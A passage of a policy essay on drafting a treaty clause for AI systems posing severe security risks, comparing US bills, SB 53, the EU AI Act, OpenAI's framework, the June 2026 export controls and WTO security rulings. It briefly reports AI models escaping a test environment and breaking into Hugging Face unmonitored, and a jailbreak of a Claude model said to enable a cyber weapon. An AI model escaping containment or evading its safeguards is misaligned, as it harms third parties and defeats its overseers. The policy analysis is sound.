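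| RAISE Act, as amended | The same, but a fall in share value does not count as damage | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same figures, with share value again left out | Safety plans, audits and, if the risk is "imminent", an order to suspend the model | Bill in the US House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | "death of not fewer than 10 individuals", $100 million in economic damage, or loss of control without harm | Emergency orders, up to a full shutdown | Bill in the US House |
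| OpenAI | "severe harm", including "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property loss | The company's own assessments and safeguards | Company policy |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", without a number | Notice to the European Commission and extra duties for the developer | In force |
| MIRI draft agreement | Ability to destroy humanity, as part of the definition of superintelligence | An international halt | Proposal |

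*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the New York law's starting date. The two federal bills were still proposals on 18 November 2026, when Crowell & Moring published *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors may have to start again. According to Trahan's office, cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California and New York under federal control.

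### Why the numbers differ so much

The thresholds in the table range from no deaths to the death of everyone, about eight billion people. They differ mostly because they trigger different measures. Suppose a measure costs *K* and removes a share *r* of a risk with likelihood *p* and harm *H*. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *H* × *r* is greater than *K*. If *p* and *r* stay the same, a measure that costs a thousand times as much needs a thousand times the harm to justify it.

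California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to produce documents. If it covers a model that turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted some staff time, so the state can reasonably set a low threshold for harm. MIRI's draft treaty would halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, at enormous cost, so only a far greater harm would justify it.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a low threshold for another reason. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so *p* is no longer a forecast. The order must be proportionate, and according to Anadolu Agency, officials could begin by limiting access or disabling one capability. The sponsors introduced the bill the same week OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.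 Anadolu Agency notes that this incident would probably not have triggered the bill's emergency powers, because it happened during an evaluation and the bill excludes structured testing. Treaty drafters should be wary of copying that exclusion, since a test in which a model breaks into somebody else's computers does real damage.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, fits the pattern less well. It uses the same 50-person threshold to determine which risks a developer must plan for and which could justify an emergency suspension order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, guesses that the drafters set the thresholds "as low as they think they can get away with". The only difference is that the risk must be "imminent" to justify an order, and the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic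 risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm would come in twenty years, so read literally, "imminent" may add almost nothing. The drafters could fix this by requiring the harm, rather than the risk, to be imminent.

Miotti's residual clause is a ban, so California's threshold of 50 deaths is too low for it. A ban at that level could end vaccine research in order to prevent an attack that would kill fewer people than a bad train crash. If the treaty also had a regulated tier, 50 deaths might be a reasonable threshold for requiring secure storage and user checks, with prohibition starting at a much higher number.

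### What to count

Deaths are the easiest harm to agree on, but counting only deaths would miss an attack that blinds thousands of people. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together and requires more than 50, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would meet its threshold, but 50 deaths with no serious injuries would not. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, misstates that bill's threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, which would include exactly 50, when the bill requires more than 50.

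Monetary thresholds need more careful drafting. SB 53 counts damage to "tangible or intangible property" and does not exclude shares, so a developer might have to argue about whether a fall in a company's market value counts. A large technology company can lose a billion dollars of market value on an ordinary day. New York and the FRONTIER Act closed this gap in SB 53's wording. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the wider term "economic damages", which would probably include the sales a shop loses when its payment system fails, even if no property is damaged.

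Inflation would also lower a fixed threshold in real terms over the life of a treaty. With 3% inflation, a billion dollars will buy in 30 years what about $410 million buys today, so the treaty would cover smaller harms each year unless somebody adjusts the sum. A fixed sum can also be too high for small states. Several Pacific island states have economies smaller than a billion dollars, and an attack could ruin one of them without reaching the threshold. A drafter could use a share of the victim state's national income as an alternative to the fixed sum.

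The phrase "a single incident" excludes harm spread across separate attacks. If someone used a toxin from the protein program in 30 attacks that each killed two people, the 60 deaths would not count as one incident. The treaty could cover such cases by treating a series of connected attacks as one incident. Slow or diffuse harms are harder to include. Carey notes that systemic risk under the EU's Act may involve the erosion of democratic processes or the reinforcement of inequality, and that such threats are hard to quantify. They may well deserve regulation, but including them in a security clause would make its scope unclear. A count of deaths and dollars would also miss some military harms. A tool that revealed the position of a country's missile submarines would not directly kill anyone, so the drafter would have to name that kind of harm separately.

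### How likely the harm must be

Suppose three imaginary systems could kill people but would cause no injuries or property damage. Each year, System A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, System B has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 40, and System C has a 1 in a billion chance of killing a million. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives the expected deaths per year: 100 for A, 4 for B and 0.001 for C.

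| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths, however unlikely | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| At least 10 deaths, however unlikely | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| More than 50 deaths, with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| More than 50 deaths, with a yearly chance of at least 1 in a million | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| At least 1 expected death a year | Covered | Covered | Missed |
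| At least 10 deaths in one incident and 1 expected death a year | Covered | Covered | Missed |

A 50-death threshold with no minimum likelihood covers C and misses B, although B has 4,000 times as many expected deaths. Lowering the threshold to 10 deaths brings in B but still covers C, along with nearly any system for which someone can describe a disaster scenario. A minimum likelihood excludes C, but the drafter has to choose it carefully, because a minimum of 1 in 1,000 a year would exclude even A, the most dangerous of the three.

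Ranking the systems by expected deaths gives a sensible order, but this measure also captures products that nobody thinks of as security risks. A navigation app with a hundred million users may well contribute to more than one death a year by distracting drivers. The test in the last row excludes the app, because each crash kills only a few people, but still covers A and B. It is therefore the best of the six tests for a regulated tier, though B's 40 deaths would hardly justify an international ban.

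Some people also think that one disaster with a million deaths is worse than a million separate deaths, because a society can recover from the separate deaths. A drafter can express this by raising the number of deaths, *N*, to a power *a* and ranking systems by *p* × *N*^*a*. When *a* is 1, the result is expected deaths. When *a* is 2, System A scores 100 million, C scores 1,000 and B scores 160, so C now counts as worse than B. C passes B when *a* is about 1.8. Governments that disagree about C may therefore agree on the facts but differ on how much extra weight a huge disaster deserves.

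A clause that gives a likelihood without a period is ambiguous, because the chance of harm grows over time. Over ten years, B's chance of killing 40 people rises from 10% to about 65%, and A's chance of killing a million rises to about 1 in 1,000. The clause should also state whether the likelihood applies to one product or to all systems of the same kind combined. A thousand independent systems like A would together have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such disaster each year, even if each stayed below a limit that the parties thought cautious.

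The statutes are less crude than the first row of the table, since SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A court would surely not call C's risk material, but it is much less clear whether it would call A's risk material, because the law has no figure for likelihood. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a duty to publish a safety plan, but probably not for a crime under a treaty.

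The FRONTIER Act's second way of dealing with likelihood is to accept risk mitigation if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. If System A were a medical tool that saved 500 lives a year, it might pass, because 500 is more than the 100 expected deaths. Many people would reject that trade when the 100 reflects a small chance of a million deaths. The balance is also harder to strike between countries than within one, since the country that gets the medical benefits may not be the one that suffers the attack.

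### When nobody knows the likelihood

These calculations require estimates of likelihood, and critics doubt that anyone can supply them. Carey argues that the AI Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, rather than as a measurable category. In finance, where the term is older, regulators can study past crises such as the one in 2008. Carey calls the risks from AI speculative and diffuse, and argues that the law leaves the companies that make the models to decide what those risks are.

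The critics are right that experience won't settle the matter soon. Even if System B existed, there would be about a 35% chance of no attack in ten years, so a government could learn little about it from a quiet decade. To rule out System A's 1 in 10,000 chance with 95% confidence, observers would need about 30,000 quiet years. An expert who gives a figure for A relies on a model of how attacks happen, and another expert can build a different one.

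A drafter can respond by replacing the numbers with qualitative tiers. OpenAI does this in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a model with "high" capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one with "critical" capability could "introduce unprecedented new pathways" to it. Placing a model in a tier doesn't require estimating how many terrorists will try to use it. Tiers would also help with another of Carey's criticisms, that the AI Act can't match its duties to the size of the risk because it sorts models into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without.

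The other substitute is a scenario test, in which the parties describe an attacker in advance, say five trained biologists with $100,000 and six months, and ask whether the protein program would let that group make a weapon they could not otherwise make. This replaces a forecast about the world with a narrower question about ability, which people can study by testing the system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "risk scenarios and threat models" for a similar purpose.

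Both substitutes still depend partly on likelihood. Negotiators who choose the five biologists are judging that such a group is likely enough to worry about, and a government that wanted the program banned would propose a group of fifty with a state laboratory. But the parties only have to argue about the scenario once, when they negotiate the treaty, instead of for every system. Words such as "credible" and "plausible" would make the test vague again unless the treaty gives examples. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, refers to "evidence of a credible risk" without defining it.

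The criticism is also weaker than it may seem, because people who can't tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 30,000 can often tell either from 1 in a billion. When the chance is 1 in a billion, usually nobody can describe a way for the harm to happen that doesn't require several very unlikely events. That rough distinction may be enough for a treaty to exclude System C.

### How much the system adds

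Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose terrorists had a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing a million people without System A and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. Expected deaths would rise from 50 to 100 a year, and A would be responsible for only the additional 50. A treaty that ignored the baseline would also cover textbooks and search engines, since they help people make weapons too. OpenAI has a similar requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats a dangerous capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

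A strict marginal test is flawed because each release raises the baseline and makes the next one look safer. Suppose one laboratory publishes a dangerous protein program and a second laboratory publishes an equally good one a month later. The second program adds almost nothing, so it would pass the test, as would every equally good program after it. Companies have an incentive to reason this way, and OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

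SB 53 contains a partial remedy. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public source is something "other than a foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because another company's chatbot already gives out the same information. The FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion but weakens it by changing another part of the definition. Where SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with weapons, the FRONTIER Act refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" and doesn't rule out other foundation models as the public source. Once a rival has put a dangerous model online for free, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available and the definition no longer applies.

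Both texts leave a gap for specialised systems. A protein-design program is not a foundation model, so it counts as an ordinary public source, like a library book. If its developer put it online, a general-purpose model could give out the same designs without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A treaty would do better to exclude every AI system from the baseline, or to fix the baseline at what people could do on a stated date. With a fixed date, the treaty would eventually restrict tools that add nothing to common knowledge, so the parties would need to update the date from time to time.

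Marginal risk is also hard to assign when two systems are dangerous only together. Suppose the protein program designs a toxin and a separate planning program works out how to produce it. With either program alone, the yearly chance of a mass attack is 1 in a million. With both, it is 100 in a million. If the planning program doesn't exist yet, the protein program adds 1 in a million. If the planning program is already public, the protein program adds 99 in a million. Its marginal risk therefore depends on which developer published first, which has nothing to do with how either program works. A standard method in game theory would average the two figures and assign 50 in a million to each program, but a regulator couldn't use that average to decide which program to restrict.

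The phrase "materially contribute", which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use, suits this case better than a strict marginal test. Both programs contribute materially to the attack, so both could fall within the definition if it covered specialised systems. The AI Kill Switch Act requires that a system's conduct "causes" the deaths, so each developer might blame the other's product. "Materially" is vague. A treaty could add that inspectors must assess a system together with the other tools its likely users can obtain.

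### Safeguards on or off

A developer will want assessors to judge the protein program with its safeguards working. Suppose System A is dangerous only through misuse, and its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts. The safeguards would cut its yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and its expected deaths from 100 to 1. Suppose there is also a 5% chance in any year that thieves have a copy without the safeguards. The overall chance becomes about 1 in 170,000, with roughly six expected deaths, and most of the remaining risk comes from the stolen copy. If anyone can download a model, users can often remove its safeguards, so the figure without safeguards is the accurate one.

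Recent incidents are a reason for caution about safeguards that developers have written down but may not be applying. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks, especially when someone lowers their safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. An assessor who had given OpenAI credit for monitoring would have underestimated the risk.

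Some of the legal texts do not make this choice clearly. SB 53 covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The word "storage" suggests that theft counts, but the law does not state how an assessor should treat safeguards. Carey finds a related gap in the EU's Act, which addresses systemic risk at the model level, although the harm may come from a system built around the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assesses capabilities and safeguards separately. A model's capabilities determine whether it reaches the high or critical level, and the quality of its safeguards determines whether OpenAI may release it. At the critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but this separation is worth keeping whatever the new version contains.

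A treaty could do the equivalent by measuring a system with its safeguards off to decide whether the clause covers it, and with them on to decide what its owner may do. Miotti's clause is a ban, so it doesn't allow for the second decision. It could outlaw a well-guarded vaccine tool if systems were measured with safeguards off. But measuring them with safeguards on would leave the tool lawful until somebody stole it, and banning the original at that point would do little about the stolen copy.

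## Deciding whose security counts and who judges it

A severity threshold sets how much harm a system must threaten, but not who must be threatened. Miotti's residual clause covers systems that pose severe "global or national" security risks, so a risk to a single state is enough. The clause does not specify which state, or who decides. These gaps are a nuisance for the protein-design program but a much worse problem for military software, because a system that makes one state safer often endangers its rival.

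### One military system, two governments

Suppose State A builds a specialised system that searches satellite and radar images for mobile missile launchers. Its rival, State B, keeps its nuclear missiles on such launchers so that some would survive a surprise attack. A's generals value the system because in a war they could destroy the launchers before B fired at A's cities. B's generals fear that A could now disarm them without warning, and they may respond by keeping their missiles ready to fire at short notice. Both sides are sincere. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself leaves another less secure.

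A would argue that the residual clause doesn't cover the system, because the system reduces the risk to A. B would reply that the clause refers to national risks in general, which include risks to B. On the wording alone, B has the better argument, because nothing in Article I(7) limits "national" to the state that owns the system. A could add that giving up the system would create a severe risk if B secretly kept a similar one, but the clause covers only the danger of having a system. A also can't claim an exemption for its armed forces, because Article II(4) applies to military use.

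A drafter could make the meaning of "national" explicit or delete the word, with different results for the two systems.

| Whose security counts | Launcher-finding system | Protein-design program |
|---|---|---|
| Only that of the state that has the system | Not covered, since it protects A | Covered if that state expects attacks at home |
| That of any party | Covered, since it endangers B | Covered if any party is at serious risk |
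| Only global security | Arguable, since it may make nuclear war more likely | Probably not covered, since a toxin doesn't spread from person to person |

If any party's security counts and each party judges its own, the number of parties can matter as much as the danger of the system. Suppose 50 states join, and each has an independent 2% chance of deciding that a certain military system poses a severe risk to it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the treaty required three such decisions, the chance would fall to about 8%. Real governments don't judge independently, because allies tend to follow each other, so requiring three decisions would protect a system less than the 8% figure suggests.

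Deleting "or national" would avoid that problem, but it would hurt states that cannot protect themselves by other means. Under a purely global test, an attack that killed 20,000 people in one small country might not count. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no developer of the most advanced models and must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. If a foreign system threatened one of these countries, a treaty that counted national risks would give its government a claim that its own law doesn't.

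A better definition would replace "national security" with mass deaths or injuries among the people of any state. The small country would still be protected, but losing a military advantage would no longer count as a harm. B could still argue that the launcher-finding system makes a nuclear strike on its cities more likely, but it would have to argue about people killed, which can be measured, rather than the balance of power.

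### Security claims in international law

Many treaties let a state put its security ahead of its obligations, and their wording affects who decides whether it may do so. A self-judging clause leaves the decision to the state, usually with words such as "it considers". In a case that Nicaragua won against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice reviewed an American security claim partly because the treaty covered measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, rather than measures that a party considered necessary. In 2008, in a dispute between Djibouti and France over help with a criminal investigation, the Court held that a state relying on a self-judging clause must still act in good faith.

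The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or if the member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A member may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm those interests.

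In April 2019, a panel ruled for the first time on who decides these points, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Central Asia. Russia invoked the emergency exception and argued that the panel had no power to review its use of the exception. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that no panel could review such a claim.

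The panel disagreed. It held that "which it considers" does not apply to the listed circumstances, because the list would be pointless if each state could decide for itself whether those circumstances existed. The panel therefore determined objectively whether there was an emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state, and it excluded ordinary political and economic disputes. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had fitted that description since 2014 and that Russia had acted during the emergency.

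The panel then defined essential security interests as those connected with a state's most basic functions, namely protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each state decides which of its concerns qualify, but it must do so in good faith, so it cannot relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must also explain the interest well enough to show that it is genuine, and must give a fuller explanation the further the situation is from armed conflict. Russia had explained very little about the interests it wanted to protect, but the panel accepted its explanation because the conflict was so close to war.

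Good faith also applies to the measures. The panel found that Russia's restrictions were not too remote from the emergency to plausibly protect the interests Russia had named. It left Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary or whether milder ones would have worked, and ruled in Russia's favor.

Governments have since lost under similar tests. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no connection between Saudi security and the kingdom's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because the global excess of steelmaking capacity that the United States cited was not a grave enough emergency. The United States rejected these rulings, insisting that the WTO could not review its security decisions, and in January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate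 Body. That body had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking appointments, so the appeal kept the rulings from taking effect.

A treaty on dangerous AI could borrow the 2019 panel's method, but only with a major change. States abuse Article XXI by exaggerating danger to escape a duty, whereas Miotti's clause creates a duty to ban, so a state that wants to keep its own system will play danger down. If the clause were self-judging, A would never conclude that its launcher-finding system posed a severe risk, and a panel would have no decision to review. The treaty would have to let B demand a reasoned answer from A, and let the panel review A's refusal to act.

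### Leaving defence out of the treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, largely avoided the problem in its 2024 Framework Convention on AI. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3 also excludes national defence, without those conditions. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

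With these exclusions, Miotti's treaty would not cover the launcher-finding system. It would cover the protein program once a university released it, but probably not if an army laboratory kept it, so a government might take the program out of the treaty by transferring it to an army laboratory. This may be tolerable in a human rights convention, since so much of the AI that affects people's rights is civilian, but in a treaty on severe security risks it would exempt many of the systems that other states fear most. Negotiators should still expect states to demand these exclusions, because the United States and the United Kingdom both signed the convention that contains them.

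### A classified threshold

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 illustrates how a government judges AI security risks by its own tests. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs US officials to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

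The executive order assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, in consultation with other officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the final decision on each model. A treaty should separate these decisions, since choosing a threshold is political and applying it is mostly technical.

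Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. They may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials select together. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, one earlier draft had a 90-day window, and an early unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory.

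The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model. The report warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or officials draw the criteria narrowly. The criteria are already narrow in one respect. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the protein program could not qualify no matter how deadly its designs were.

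Officials met their deadline of 1 August. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House meeting about it that week and agreed to the arrangement.

Nolan (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites reports that the framework covers state-of-the-art closed-source models that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework, although Washington worries about those from China.

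The companies thus accepted a test much like Miotti's without knowing exactly what it meant. They could accept that uncertainty because a company that dislikes the government's reading can stop taking part, whereas a state that did so under a treaty would be in breach. DiMolfetta (2026) reported at the end of August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA's deputy director had still not said which companies were participating.

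There is a good case for keeping part of this secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the test questions might also train a model to score just below the threshold. These arguments justify hiding the questions, but they give much weaker support for hiding the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export-control rules have for decades set public limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

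Secrecy is a bigger problem between rival states than within one country. American companies may trust the NSA's score without seeing the test, but B would never scrap a military system because A's intelligence agency had privately scored it badly. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects to the arrangement even within the United States. Nolan quotes her argument that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

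### The June 2026 export controls

Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models at the time. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

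Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

Commerce eased the controls on 26 June with a new letter that let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes that letter. According to The Indian Express (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look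 for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Sources give different reasons for the controls. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Gizmodo notes that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards, in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

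Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that the jailbreak was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

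The marginal risk was close to zero if Anthropic is right, but it may have been large if Sacks is. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the government has not published its evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for the assessment work (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments did not have to review the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter telling a company that it needs one.

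Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, usually to stop exports to particular buyers, and that public rules often follow. It calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted every foreign national, even though one regulation it cites as a legal basis concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

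It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. The Commerce Department has said in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which, as Rozenshtein points out, suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

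Commerce could reply that access may in time give away the technology, because users can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. It could also argue that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review is more sceptical, noting that the rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as a release of its source code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

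The government's strongest argument is speed. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, while publishing a draft rule and collecting comments takes months. If a jailbreak had turned a public model into a weapon, a slow procedure would have been useless. Secrecy also has some justification, because describing the jailbreak publicly would have taught others to use it. However, Commerce could have named the kind of harm it feared without revealing the method, and an emergency would not have prevented it from publishing its reasons after 30 June.

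The government's silence also made it harder to rule out that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the controls. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

The ban might pass the 2019 panel's test, which would apply to trade in services because the exception there has almost the same wording. The government would have to show an emergency in international relations. A jailbreak in one company's product is hardly that, though tension with Russia or China might be. If the government could show an emergency, it would easily meet the rest of the test. Keeping a hacking tool from foreign military intelligence is a genuine security interest, and barring Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers is a crude but not implausible way to protect it. The test is designed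 to catch pretexts rather than excessive measures, so a treaty that authorises bans should also require them to be proportionate.

### Bills that name a decision-maker

Two bills in Congress would replace such improvised decisions with a legal procedure. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make reviews mandatory for "covered foundation models". According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

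The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations to deploy its model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could also be deployed because an overworked agency ran out of time.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would have a civilian department, Commerce, decide which AI models are covered. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to US national security or public safety, and designate the models concerned. The Secretary would consult developers, academics and security experts. Developers of designated models would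 have to report certain events and capabilities within seven days, including abilities that could materially help someone develop a biological weapon. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

| Measure | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Could it cover the protein program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA | No | No, since it measures only cyber capabilities |
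| June 2026 letter | Commerce Department | No | Perhaps, as an export of technology |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules from Commerce | At least partly, through regulations | Probably not, since it covers foundation models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Yes, through regulations | Yes, if the Secretary designates it |

Moran's bill is the more useful model for a residual clause. "Significant risks" is as vague as Miotti's "severe" risks, but the bill gives a named official a deadline for turning the phrase into thresholds. It also doesn't require a model to be general. Omitting that requirement is easier because a developer whose model the Secretary wrongly designates has to file reports, not destroy the model.

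A U.S. Senate bill (2026) would instead establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill refers to tasks that pose a serious risk to "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". A treaty should leave out "national economic security" because it is much broader than the 2019 panel's idea of essential security, and a government might use it against a foreign company simply for selling a better product.

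None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026, and they face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. The two House bills also frame risk only from an American point of view. Moran's bill refers to "the national security of the United States", so a model that endangered only Belgium would meet its test only if the Secretary found some threat to American security or to public safety. That is normal in domestic law, but if a treaty took the same approach, each party would have its own definition of dangerous AI.

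### Choosing a judge

The simplest treaty wording would cover any AI system that "a Party considers" to pose a severe risk to its security. Governments would sign this readily, because each could ban the systems it feared within its own territory and keep the ones it valued. But they can already do that without a treaty. B could ban A's launcher-finding software only in B's own territory, where A wouldn't have put it anyway, and the developers of the protein program could still move abroad.

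A treaty with reviewable national judgement would let each state decide first but require written reasons, which a panel could check. The panel would need more power than the 2019 panel had, because it would have to review refusals to act as well as actions, and judge whether a ban was proportionate. It could read classified evidence in private while publishing the threshold it applied. A state could still act within hours in an emergency, as Commerce did, but its order might lapse after 60 days unless it had published its reasons. This arrangement suits cases where one state wants another to restrict a civilian system. Its weakness, as the steel dispute showed, is that a powerful state can lose a case and continue as before.

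Under an international finding, a system would count as dangerous once a common body decided so, and every party would have to act. This approach fits the protein program best, because a ban in one country does little about a file that people can copy from another. The United Nations Security Council can already declare a threat to the peace and bind every member state, but a veto can block such a decision. A new body without a veto could act more often, if states agreed on how to set one up, but it would still depend on their staying in the treaty. The NPT lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its departure under that clause in 2003.

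For civilian systems that could cause mass deaths in any country, the most sensible arrangement is for an international body to make the finding, with reviewable national orders covering the weeks before it decides. The launcher-finding system probably doesn't belong in the residual clause. No judge can decide whether it makes the world more secure without siding with A or B, and A would not hand over the evidence. The two governments would do better to negotiate a limit that names this kind of system and applies equally to both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles in 1987.

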